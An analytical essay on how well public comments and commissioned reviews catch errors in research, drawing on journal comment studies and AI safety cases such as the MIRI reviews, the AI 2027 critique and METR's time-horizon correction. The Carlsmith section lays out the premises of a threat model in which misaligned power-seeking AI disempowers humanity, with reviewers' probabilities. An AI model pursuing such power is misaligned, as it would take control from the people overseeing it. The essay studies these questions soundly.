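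Most of the remaining comments were not criticism either. In a coded sample, about 8.5% of the articles with comments had one that directly criticized the work, or roughly 0.4% of all PLOS articles. This underestimates substantive criticism, because the coders filed many remarks about flawed methods under "discussion". Wakeling and colleagues estimate that 3.5% of articles received any comment on their academic content, so the true figure is between roughly 0.4% and 3.5%.

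Commenting also became rarer as the largest of these journals, PLOS ONE, grew. Readers commented on 29.5% of its 2007 articles and 3.3% of its 2015 articles. The newer articles' shorter time online can't explain much of the drop, since 86.5% of comments arrive within a year.

Preprints do slightly better. Carneiro, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints*, studied two servers that host biology and medical manuscripts before refereeing. Of the 52,736 preprints posted there in 2020, 7.3% had a comment by the following March. The team examined 1,125 comments that addressed a preprint's content and came from someone other than its authors. About 62% contained a criticism, correction or suggestion, but only 8.7% openly questioned a conclusion, and fewer than 2% offered new data or analyses. The median comment was 43 words long. Comments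 from organized efforts, such as journal clubs and graduate classes, had a median of 426 words, and 74 of the 75 contained a criticism, correction or suggestion. (Nobody checked whether any of these comments led authors to change anything.)

A comment on a preprint doesn't necessarily mean that an outsider has read it. *Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019* (Malički, Costello and colleagues, 2021) covered 1,983 preprints with exactly one comment each. The preprints' own authors wrote 31% of these comments. Of the rest, 12% were full review reports and 10% pointed out a problem.

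The lowest comment rate comes from PubMed Commons, which let researchers comment on anything in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. According to NCBI's *PubMed Commons to be Discontinued* (2018), users had commented on 6,000 of 28 million articles, or about 0.02%, when the US government closed it after four years. The 28 million include decades of old papers that few people still read, so the rate isn't comparable with the others.

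PubMed Commons also required commenters to have published research and to use their real names. PubPeer, which allows anonymity, had about 54,000 comments by then (Jefferson and Doshi, 2018, *RIP PubMed commons*). The real-name rule probably explains part of the difference. Mike Tatham of the University of Dundee, who had commented on two papers, wrote under the closure notice that public criticism was a professional risk, and that many papers in the field go unchallenged even though researchers know they are flawed. If he is right, the low count on PubMed Commons partly reflects people who noticed errors and kept quiet.

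Others send their criticism privately. *The experiences of COVID-19 preprint authors*, a survey of 673 researchers, found that more than half had received feedback on their preprints, but only 41.6% of the feedback was public. About 17% of the authors had received feedback on the preprint server, so a count of comments there would have missed most of the feedback.

The share of papers with comments limits the share of errors that comments at that site can catch. If errors are spread evenly across papers and 7% of papers have comments, the comments can't expose more than 7% of the errors. The limit is higher if commenters pick the papers with the most errors. A high comment rate doesn't guarantee that any errors are caught, because the comments may only offer praise. If a paper has no comments, it may have no errors, or the process that leads from an error to a correction may have failed at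 any early step.

### Two journal trials

Two journals tried harder to get comments. In 1996 the *Medical Journal of Australia* began posting accepted articles and their referees' reports online before printing the articles. *The Medical Journal of Australia Internet peer-review study* (Bingham, Higgins and colleagues, 1998) reports that 28 of the 56 articles received a total of 52 comments, and that authors changed seven articles in response.

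Those seven changes are better evidence for informal review than any of the comment rates, because they came after refereeing had finished. In one article out of eight, readers prompted changes that refereeing had not. But the published summary doesn't show how many of the changes corrected material errors, and most of the comments were short. Bingham and Van Der Weyden (1998) also caution in *Peer review on the Internet* that the participating authors and referees were volunteers, who may not be typical.

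*Report of Nature's peer review trial* (Campbell, 2006) describes a 2006 trial in which *Nature* put submitted papers online for signed public comments while its referees reviewed them as usual. Authors agreed to include 71 of the 1,369 papers that the journal sent to referees during the trial. Of these 71 papers, 33 received no comments. The other 38 received 92 comments in total, more than half of them on eight papers. *Nature* had advertised the trial on its home page, sent email alerts and contacted scientists directly. The trial's pages drew about 5,600 views a week, and readers left roughly one comment per thousand views.

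(Later accounts have garbled both trials. Patel and Chan write that readers reviewed only seven of the 56 Australian articles, which is the number that authors changed, and that only five papers in the *Nature* trial received comments.)

*Nature*'s editors rated each comment from 1 (actively unhelpful) to 5 (influenced the decision beyond what referees had said). No comment scored a 5, and no editor reported that a comment had affected a decision. Only four scored a 4, meaning they made major points in line with the referees'. The average score was 1.8 for technical value and 2.6 for editorial value, which covered remarks on a paper's context and significance.

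This evidence is unusually direct because the same papers went through both kinds of review. It favors referees, at least as a source of advice to editors. It doesn't compare recall, because nobody knew how many errors the papers contained, and an editor could give a low score to a correct objection that made no difference to acceptance. Authors rated the comments more favorably than editors did. Of the 14 survey respondents whose papers had received comments, ten called them somewhat or very useful.

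David Schoppik, a neuroscientist, read two of the papers hoping to comment but didn't, and explained why under Campbell's report. Writing a worthwhile comment would have taken far more time than reading the paper, and Schoppik saw no sign that it would count for anything. Schoppik had also read the papers only about as closely as any others not immediately needed for work, which wasn't closely enough to criticize them in public. Many of the thousands of page views probably came from people who read no more closely than that.

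Asking people individually doesn't solve the problem. In a PLOS blog post, a PLOS ONE author described emailing 166 people and getting eight comments. The *British Journal of Surgery* tried to compare an open online forum with ordinary refereeing, but most of the last papers on the forum got only one review each. Open Pharma's *Bold attempt at studying open peer review flops badly* calls the comparison meaningless for that reason.

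### Whether comments reach the papers that matter

A low comment rate would be less worrying if the comments went to the most important papers. Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers, important decisions depend on 40 of them, and commenters discuss 50, including 30 of those 40. They have covered only 5% of the papers but 75% of the important ones. A pattern like this is quite plausible in AI safety, since many posts are preliminary notes that nobody will build on.

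Comments cluster on a few preprints. *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* (Fraser, Brierley and colleagues, 2021) lists the most-commented preprints from early in the pandemic. A study of how many people in Santa Clara County, California, had antibodies to the virus received 582 comments, and the next preprint on the list received 149. Others high on the list were about hydroxychloroquine and an "uncanny similarity" between the new virus and HIV. Governments, doctors and the public might have acted on these papers.

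But scandal also attracts comments. The most-commented PLOS article, with 206 comments, was a study of hand coordination that mentioned "the Creator". The eighth most-commented had 46 comments, all by its own author, correcting the order of the references.

Wakeling and colleagues found that articles with academic comments averaged 39.7 citations, against 24.6 for those with only other kinds of comment. Articles with direct criticism had slightly fewer citations than other commented articles, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These comparisons don't show whether commenters favor influential papers, because they leave out the 95% of articles that had no comments.

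### What informal reviewers do

Counts also can't measure how carefully a commenter has read. Patel and Chan studied this through a digital ethnography, in which Patel took part in the online communities where people criticize research. For about four months in 2024, Patel read Twitter, Bluesky, Reddit, LinkedIn and academic blogs daily, and both researchers checked each case again after nine and twelve months. They collected more than 100 cases, judged 32 detailed enough to consider, and analyzed ten that differed in subject, platform and prominence.

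They conclude that informal reviewers check more deeply than referees usually do. Their name for this is "intensive infrastructural inversion", and it involves working out how a result came to be, for instance by downloading the data and code and reconstructing what the researchers did with them. The reviewers then met resistance from authors, editors and publishers, which Patel and Chan compare to an immune response. It isn't universal. When members of a schizophrenia forum objected that researchers had quoted their posts without consent, the authors agreed to a retraction, and the notice appeared about six months after the paper. Patel and Chan think that such voluntary retractions are rare. (The complaint was also about ethics and not about an error in the findings.)

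Patel admits to a "strong bias against formal peer review" and to having focused on reviews that expose problems. The sample would therefore hardly ever include an outsider who read a paper closely and found nothing wrong, or one who skimmed it and moved on. Patel also liked and shared the reviewers' posts, and did not try to establish definitively whether their criticisms were right. The study is good evidence that some outsiders do painstaking work that few referees have time for, but the typical commenter may be nothing like them. Patel and Chan say that informal review sometimes fails spectacularly, and leave those failures for a later paper.

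### Counting comments on AI safety work

Nobody appears to have published comparable counts for LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or OpenReview, the site where ICLR hosts submissions and their reviews. Anyone could produce them, because the posts and comments are public and dated.

A useful measure would be the share of posts on which somebody other than the author alleges a specific error. The share with any comment would not be very informative, because LessWrong exists for discussion and would probably have a much higher share than PLOS. To estimate the share with alleged errors, a team could list every AI safety post from a year that ended at least twelve months ago, including posts with no comments, and count a post only once if it appears on both forums. It would then draw 400 at random and record whether each comment alleges an error, whether the author concedes, and whether the text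 changes. If 10% of the sampled posts had an alleged error, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. On OpenReview, the team would have to separate public comments from those by assigned referees.

Two people should classify the comments independently, because the categories are hard to apply consistently. When Wakeling and colleagues first classified comments, agreement between their coders was below 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement reached 0.72 only after they simplified the scheme.

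The team should also report the result weighted by readership or citations, in case commenters concentrate on influential posts. The count would still miss some reviewing, because authors often circulate drafts privately, and deleting a post after a devastating comment removes the evidence. Even a perfect count would measure only how many errors people alleged, not recall.

### What authors say about refereeing

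Defenders of peer review often cite a survey in which 89% of authors said that refereeing had improved their last published paper. The Publishing Research Consortium, a group of publishers and their trade associations, paid for the survey of 3,040 academics. Backreaction's *Peer Review III* (2008), a blog post by one of the respondents, quotes the original wording, which is about improvement in general. The official summary, Ware (2008), in *Peer Review*, gives figures for each type of improvement. Presentation was the most common, at 94%, followed by language at 86% and references at 78%. Only 64% said that referees had identified scientific errors, and 51% statistical errors.

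Only authors who had already said that their paper improved received these detailed questions. If the 64% is a share of that group, about 57% of all the authors had a scientific error identified. That is still a lot, and it counts in favor of refereeing. The figure also leaves out errors that led journals to reject a paper for good, because the question was about published work.

But the survey asked whether referees found anything, and recall depends on how much they missed. If a paper has *k* errors and its referees have an independent chance *r* of finding each one, the chance that they find at least one is

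1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ.

With two errors per paper, a recall of 40% would lead 64% of authors to report that referees had found an error. With eight errors per paper, a recall of 12% would produce the same figure. Authors can't tell these situations apart because they don't know about the errors that everyone missed. Ware notes that other studies have found statistical mistakes in many published papers, so the low figure of 51% more likely means that referees overlook such mistakes than that authors rarely make them.

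Other surveys are about as favorable and no more specific. In *Peer Review Survey 2009* (2009), 91% of researchers said that refereeing had improved their last paper, most of all in the discussion section. In a survey of *Nature* authors that Campbell cites, 74% agreed that the process had improved their paper, 20% were neutral and 6% disagreed.

Two AI safety researchers say they got much less out of peer review. One, who has several physics publications, recalls only one useful comment from a referee, which pointed out a typo in an equation. The other says the strongest objection to a paper came from online commenters, not referees. Both chose to speak up, so we can't infer much from their accounts about how common the experience is.

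Opinions about informal review are even harder to interpret, because few people had tried it. In the 2008 survey, 37% of respondents thought review after publication was effective, but only 8% had experienced it as authors.

Researchers can also be satisfied with peer review without trusting it. A survey of 3,000 researchers a decade after the 2009 one found that they had become more satisfied with peer review. But according to *Quality, trust & peer review* (2019), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, they no longer relied on it to guarantee quality and often cross-checked published research themselves.

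## Case records of commissioned reviews

A client who commissions a review knows that somebody has agreed to read the work, unlike an author waiting for comments. Nobody appears to have measured what share of errors commissioned reviewers find in AI safety research. But a few sets of reviews are public, and they show what kinds of problems the reviewers raised and what happened next.

### The MIRI reviews

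The fullest record comes from Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision about funding MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy, its advisers, the outside reviewers and one staff member wrote 17 reviews of five MIRI results. Nine of the reviews are public, covering three papers. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Kumar, is about a logic for reasoning about proofs in a copy of itself. *Inductive Coherence* proposes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies how to predict the results of computations that are too long to run.

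In his public reply, Soares answered 24 numbered excerpts from the reviews. Sorting them takes some judgment, but they divide roughly like this:

| Subject of the excerpt | Excerpts | Soares accepted at least part |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3 | 2 |
| Evidence | 3 | 2 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 |
| Importance | 11 | 4 |
| No real criticism | 6 | – |

Soares accepted five of the seven criticisms that were not about importance: gaps in a proof, an inaccurate sentence in a blog post, a missing case study, a lack of natural examples, and odd notation. Only the gaps in the proof led to a documented change in a paper.

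The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues concerns an algorithm that chooses among a pool of forecasters. If one of them makes the best possible predictions, the algorithm's predictions eventually match that forecaster's. An outside reviewer of the proof wrote that "the validity of the results cannot be established". The proof requires a forecaster's good and bad luck to average out to zero, given everything observed before each prediction. According to the reviewer, one definition also included information about the final length of the sequence of predictions, which depends on the future. The proof also used a random number in an inequality that holds only for fixed numbers. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be fixed with considerable effort, and suggested a remedy for the second problem.

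Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". His coauthor Jessica Taylor wrote a clarification, and MIRI updated the paper. In a footnote to the revised version, Garrabrant and colleagues call one of the disputed definitions "somewhat ill-defined" and tighten it. They also handle the random number much as the reviewer suggested. The theorem did not change, so the flaw was real but apparently not a material error.

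The revised proof still contains a slip. At one point it bounds a probability by

exp(−*b*Λ) / (1 − exp(−*c*/*m*²)),

where *b* and *c* are positive constants and *m* is a whole number of at least 1. It then replaces *m* with 1, as if the bound would still hold. But the fraction is smallest when *m* is 1, so the inequality points the wrong way. The theorem survives, because a later step brings in a factor of exp(−*bm*), which shrinks much faster than the fraction grows. None of the published reviews mentions this slip, though it may have entered with the revision.

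Neither of the other two published reviews of the paper identified the gaps in the main proof. An adviser called the technical quality reasonable. The second outside reviewer complained of hand-waving and doubted the argument that no algorithm can reliably keep up with the best forecaster in hindsight, a claim the first reviewer considered trivially true. The two reviewers may have been using different definitions. In the paper's example, forecasters predict coin flips. After the flips, someone who always said heads or someone who always said tails will often look better than someone who said 50%, but nobody could have expected beforehand that either of those two would do better.

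The first reviewer listed four problems with the proofs, and the second described two specific problems elsewhere, so the lists didn't overlap. Chapman's estimator would put the total at 14 problems, or at four if neither of the second reviewer's problems is real. No independent person checked which problems were real, so even this unusually complete record can't support an estimate of recall.

Soares also chose which excerpts to answer. He did not respond to the first reviewer's objection that the paper wrongly described earlier work by Joulani and colleagues as assuming bounded delays, and the description is still in the revised paper. Some of the reviewers' statements were also doubtful. An adviser wrote that one of MIRI's ideas had never appeared in peer-reviewed work, but Soares pointed to a refereed conference paper on it. When the first reviewer asked why the authors had not tried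 a simple standard algorithm, Soares replied that they had built the coin example to show why that algorithm fails.

### What the commission added to refereeing

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper had already passed refereeing at ITP 2015, a conference on software for checking proofs. Three of the public commissioned reviews cover it, and no reviewer alleged an incorrect result. The outside reviewer pointed out that the authors had not tried their method on a real self-updating program and seemed not to have built the checker for proofs inside the logic that such a program would need. The reviewer thought non-experts might easily miss this second gap. The two advisers mainly added doubts about the work's practical relevance.

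These points are useful to a funder, but they mostly concern how far the work had progressed. The authors had already suggested a case study as the next step, and the conference's referees may have raised the same points privately. The outside reviewer did not vouch for the software, writing only that the authors had "presumably" tested it.

Commissioned reviewers may also lack expertise. Both advisers who reviewed this paper said they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit. The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and Open Philanthropy had trouble finding even one suitable reviewer. It also had a program officer, Daniel Dewey, spend about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, but was still not confident that it fully understood the work.

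Most of the criticism was about importance because Open Philanthropy mostly asked about importance. One outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* left the question about soundness blank, but gave five reasons why the work might not be useful and remarked in passing that the theorems "seem correct". This was probably a sensible use of the reviewer's time for a grant decision, but it seriously limits the use of these reviews for estimating how many errors experts can find, since a reviewer who wrote nothing about a proof may not have checked it.

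Before the reviews began, Soares sent Open Philanthropy his predictions. He gave the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues a 35% chance of a bad reception from outside reviewers, 57% for "meh" and 8% for good. He also expected complaints that the paper ignored standard simplifications. Both of its outside reviewers were unimpressed, and the complaints came. But Soares had also written that serious technical flaws would be quite surprising, and the paper's main proof turned out to have gaps. He had given the ITP paper only a 10% chance of a good outside review, and it got one. Soares seems to have found it easier to predict that readers would be unimpressed than to know where the proofs were weak.

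### The Carlsmith reviews

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the argument for catastrophe into premises and gives each a probability. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, which sent a 2021 draft to reviewers with a list of questions. It asked them for rough probabilities and explained that their answers would go to Carlsmith to improve the next version. These instructions are preserved at the top of Aschenbrenner's review, in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021).

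Twelve of these reviews are public. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later collected reviews from 21 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Each premise in the table assumes that the earlier ones are true, and the period ends in 2070.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Range among reviewers | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building advanced AI that plans and understands power becomes feasible | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
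| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10–95% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is disempowered | 40% | under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | under 0.1% to 98% | 40% |

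(The ranges leave out Soares, who reviewed a version with three premises. The lowest figure in the last row may come from a reviewer misreading the premise.)

Multiplying Carlsmith's figures gives about 5%. The reviewers' overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. The highest was from Soares, who calculated it as 85% × 95% × 95% in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

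Several reviewers objected in opposite directions. Aschenbrenner thought that Carlsmith had underestimated how well competition would restrain misaligned AI systems, much as countries and companies restrain one another now. Carlsmith replied that AI systems might restrain one another while leaving humans behind, just as competition among humans has not kept chimpanzees in power. Soares thought that civilization would respond incompetently even if alignment were fairly easy. He also argued that splitting a catastrophe into many steps tends to produce too low a probability, partly because people estimating each step fail to assume that all the earlier ones have happened.

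The superforecasters' answers show that the number of steps can affect the estimate. Their overall estimate was 1%, but multiplying their figures for the six premises gives about 0.2%. This gap is a reason to ask forecasters for the overall probability separately. It doesn't prove that Carlsmith's 5% has the same problem, and the medians of different people's answers don't have to multiply to their median overall estimate.

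Estimates of 0.5% and 77% can't both be close to right, so some of these reviews must contain large mistakes, but nobody can yet say which. If no catastrophe happens by 2070, that would be weak evidence against an estimate of 5% and stronger evidence against 77%.

Carlsmith's replies to Aschenbrenner and Soares mostly clarify terms and defend the argument, and the public record doesn't appear to link any correction to a particular review. A year after the draft, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, further from the reviewers' median. The superforecasters' lower estimates made him somewhat more skeptical of his own view, but he did not move far toward theirs because their written arguments had not persuaded him. The reviews were better at showing readers which premises people disagreed about than at finding errors that everyone could recognize.

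### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic test more factual claims and depend on information that no commenter could get. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

The following month, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

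If METR is right, this is the most consequential catch in the public record of commissioned safety reviews, because the pace of AI-assisted research directly affects which precautions Anthropic should take. An outsider reading only the August report would have had little chance of noticing the problem, so the case is good evidence that access can help commissioned reviewers catch problems that referees or public commenters would miss.

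Outsiders can't fully check METR's analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave readers relying heavily on the judgment of METR, which has made a modelling mistake of its own. A second evaluator with the same access could look for errors in METR's analysis without making the evidence public.

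It is also unclear what difference the finding made. On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. METR may have influenced the decision, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

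### The client's choices

A client can affect the result of a review by influencing which work is reviewed. MIRI nominated the work for the 2016 review, but Open Philanthropy asked for a selection that favored newer staff, partly to avoid papers that its adviser Paul Christiano might have helped write. Soares thought a MIRI paper on a problem in game theory, which was not among the five results reviewed, had at least a 40% chance of a good reception from outside reviewers. That was higher than the chance he gave any of the papers for which he made detailed predictions. Open Philanthropy had a reasonable motive, but we can't tell from the reviews how MIRI's best work would have fared.

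The choice of reviewer can matter even more. In 2017 a machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. Open Philanthropy (2017) cited this review as one of its two main reasons for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It had not previously found anyone as well regarded who was comparably excited about MIRI's research. After hearing from its own advisers, it was still skeptical on balance.

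The new review covered newer work, which may have been better. MIRI (2016) had said that two of the papers the earlier reviewers found unimportant led directly to logical induction. If so, those reviewers may have underestimated the papers' value even if they judged the contents correctly. But a client who asks enough reviewers will usually find an enthusiastic one. If each qualified reviewer has a 10% chance of loving a piece of work, there is a 72% chance that at least one of 12 will. Readers therefore need to know how many people a client asked, including those who declined or whose reviews stayed private.

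In 2016, Open Philanthropy published all the outside reviews of the three finished papers, including the harsh ones, and explained what it had left out. Of the eight unpublished reviews, four concerned an unfinished draft, two concerned a result that was confidential at the time, and two were advisers' reviews of the finished papers. One of the four advisers had not given permission to publish. An economist who reviewed the Carlsmith report also declined to make the review public. If a client publishes none of the reviews it commissions, outsiders can't count them, so the public cases probably come from clients who are unusually willing to be criticized.

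The Unjournal, a nonprofit that pays experts to evaluate research already available online, reduces the client's influence in a different way. It publishes the evaluations itself, along with any reply from the authors, and it usually isn't the authors' employer or a funder deciding on a grant. But it concentrates on economics and other social sciences, so it is better suited to evaluating a paper on AI policy or AI's economic effects than a proof about forecasters or an experiment on a language model.

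## Case records of comments and unsolicited critiques

Unsolicited critics choose what to read and when to stop. A few of their critiques of AI safety work are documented well enough to trace an error from its discovery to its effect on the result. Because of survivorship bias, these cases can't show how often such critiques succeed, but they show what outsiders found, what they missed and how authors responded.

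### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It came with a model forecasting when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The group said hundreds of people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had reviewed the text, though some had seen only parts of it. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

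In June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of *AI 2027* almost as long as the forecast. The physicist had at first been content to wait for the predictions to fail, but wrote the critique because the forecast kept spreading.

The model starts from the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In early 2025 this was about 15 minutes. In one version of the model, the length first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

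*t* = (*T*/*α*) × [1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ],

where *T* is 4.5 months and *α* is 0.1. However large *n* gets, *t* never exceeds 45 months, so the curve reaches infinitely long tasks in under four years from any starting point.

For example, one of the forecasters required an AI that could do tasks of about 1.5 months, or roughly 250 working hours. Getting there from 15 minutes takes ten doublings and 29 months. Getting there from 15 *nanoseconds* takes about 46 doublings but only 45 months, so an AI that is 60 billion times worse arrives just 15 months or so later. (This leaves out uncertainty and the model's further speed-up from AI helping with AI research. A Reddit user ran the simulation with 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely date was still in 2026, although the median was 2035.)

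The forecast described this curve in words, without an equation, which may be why the earlier reviewers didn't object to it. Whether it counts as an error is debatable, since a curve can be a reasonable approximation over a few years and absurd after that. Eli Lifland, one of the model's two main forecasters, replied to this and titotal's other objections:

| titotal's objection | Lifland's response |
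|---|---|
| A graph the group had tweeted did not show a typical run of the model | Accepted, with an apology |
| Shorter delays before release are not evidence that progress is accelerating | Accepted; argument removed |
| Forecasts for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, clashed with the trend in task length | Accepted; perhaps RE-Bench should not be in the model |
| The "exponential" version grows faster than exponentially once AI speeds up research | Accepted as a failure of communication |
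| The shrinking doubling time is arbitrary | Partly accepted, but titotal's alternative seemed less plausible |
| Much of the model has no empirical support | Disputed; the necessary data do not exist |
| The assumed maximum score on RE-Bench is a guess | Agreed that it is a guess, but thought this better than fitting no curve |
| The speed-up from AI doing AI research is badly modelled | Not examined closely; seemed reasonable |

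The mistake about release delays is the easiest to verify. Suppose a company finishes one model in January and releases it seven months later, in August. It finishes the next model the following January and releases it after one month, in February. The releases are six months apart even though the models were finished a year apart. Shrinking delays therefore make progress look faster than it is, but the forecasters had used them as a reason to expect faster growth.

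The AI Futures Project awarded titotal $500 under its bounty program. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly move the group's overall median date, but said in a later edit that it was plausible the resulting changes would. If they did, titotal had found a material error about two and a half months after publication, when most of the audience had already read the forecast.

It is hard to tell how much titotal changed the model. Lifland posted an updated version on June 8, before the critique appeared, and it already addressed some of the objections. But the two had been corresponding, so titotal may have prompted some of those improvements too.

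In December 2025 the group released a new model, which predicted that AI would fully automate coding about three years later than the old one had. The group said this was mostly because it expected a smaller speed-up from AI research assistance before full automation. None of the mistakes Lifland had accepted in June concerned that speed-up, so they probably account for little of the three years. But titotal had also criticized the speed-up, in the part of the critique that Lifland had not examined closely. The most valuable objection may therefore have been one the group initially set aside, although the group could also have changed its mind for other reasons.

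### METR's time horizons

The 15-minute figure came from METR, the nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's risk reports. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system is predicted to complete half the time. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

To calculate it, METR fits a curve to each system's successes and failures:

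*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)ᵝ,

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the *h* and β that made the observed results most likely. But as METR later explained, the software also subtracted a penalty that grew with β². Statisticians often use such penalties, known as regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise. This one made every curve too shallow.

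Suppose an AI succeeds on two-thirds of a test's six-hour tasks, and the test has few longer tasks to constrain the rest of the curve. If β is 1, the 50% horizon is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is three hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.8, the 50% horizon rises to 14.3 hours and the 80% horizon falls to 2.5 hours.

METR corrected the mistake on March 3, 2026, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The changelog in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the fix, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions a "modelling error correction", but neither these nor METR's longer explanation names the person who found the mistake. We therefore can't tell whether that person was an outsider or on METR's staff. If the penalty had been there since the first estimates in March 2025, the mistake lasted almost a year, during which METR's analysis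 code was public.

The error was material because correcting it changed a headline number, but that number was already very uncertain. Two days after the fix, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The correction lowered the estimate by at most 20%, so the uncorrected figure was at most about 15 hours, well inside that interval.

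The penalty generally lowered the 80% horizons, so the 15 minutes that *AI 2027* started from may have been slightly too low. In the accelerating version of that model, starting from 18 minutes instead would bring the date forward by only about two weeks.

### What METR's critics looked at

METR's graph attracted far more critics than most safety research does. Witkin, one of the harshest, argued in *Against the METR graph* that the graph supports no meaningful conclusions. Witkin does not mention the penalty and mainly criticizes the human completion times, which mostly came from people METR's staff knew. METR paid these people by the hour, with bonuses for speed, and usually had only a few attempt each task. On a handful of tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired.

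Much of this evidence came from METR's own papers, including their appendices. Witkin mostly added the argument that the limitations were serious enough to invalidate the result, and that argument is harder to settle than a claim that the code contains a mistake.

If every recorded time is too long by the same factor, the horizons are wrong but their doubling time is right. Witkin replied that the distortion is probably larger for longer tasks, because expertise saves more time on them. To see how this would matter, suppose that

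recorded time = *k* × (true time)ᵞ.

The constant *k* doesn't affect the doubling time. But if γ is 1.2, a recorded doubling time of seven months corresponds to a true one of 7 × 1.2, or 8.4 months. The horizons would then be growing noticeably more slowly, but still exponentially.

In late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty about human times affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less robust. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. So Witkin was right to distrust the exact horizons, but the trend held up better than the critique suggested. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could affect the doubling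 time. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

Another critic had written some of the tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* recalculated the trend using only tasks that had been kept private, in case AI systems had memorized the others. This checks for a problem with the tasks, not for a mistake in fitting the curve. One of METR's authors replied that the error bars became 6.9 times as wide because the remaining data had fewer tasks and covered about two years instead of six.

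METR later ran a similar check itself. Removing the public tasks generally changed the 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a few research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

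In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* came closer to identifying the mistake. It pointed out that only 14 tasks had estimated lengths between one and four hours, the range in which the best models had progressed that year, and questioned the curve that METR fitted to them. A shortage of data on long tasks also gave the penalty its large influence over the strongest models' scores. But the critique did not point out that the software was fitting the wrong curve.

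Some of METR's other choices matter more than the mistake did. Reasonable alternatives to its curve reduce recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Fithian dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty turned out to be nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both jumps look equally large on METR's graph.

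METR had conceded part of this before the correction. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors stood by the core results but wrote that many people overstated the precision of the measurements.

### Whether earlier review would have helped

In May 2026, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that outside experts could have helped METR avoid some errors if they had reviewed its proposal or draft. (The same post recommended a paid review service that the writer had mistaken for part of an academic publisher. A commenter noticed, and the writer corrected the post.)

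This is most plausible for the human completion times. An expert in research design could have objected to hourly pay before METR had spent any money, and only a review of the proposal could have changed how METR collected the data. But METR already knew about several of the other weaknesses. One author told the task contributor that they had made about as few tasks as they could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good tasks are expensive. A reviewer who asked for more tasks would have been right, but METR might not have been able to afford them.

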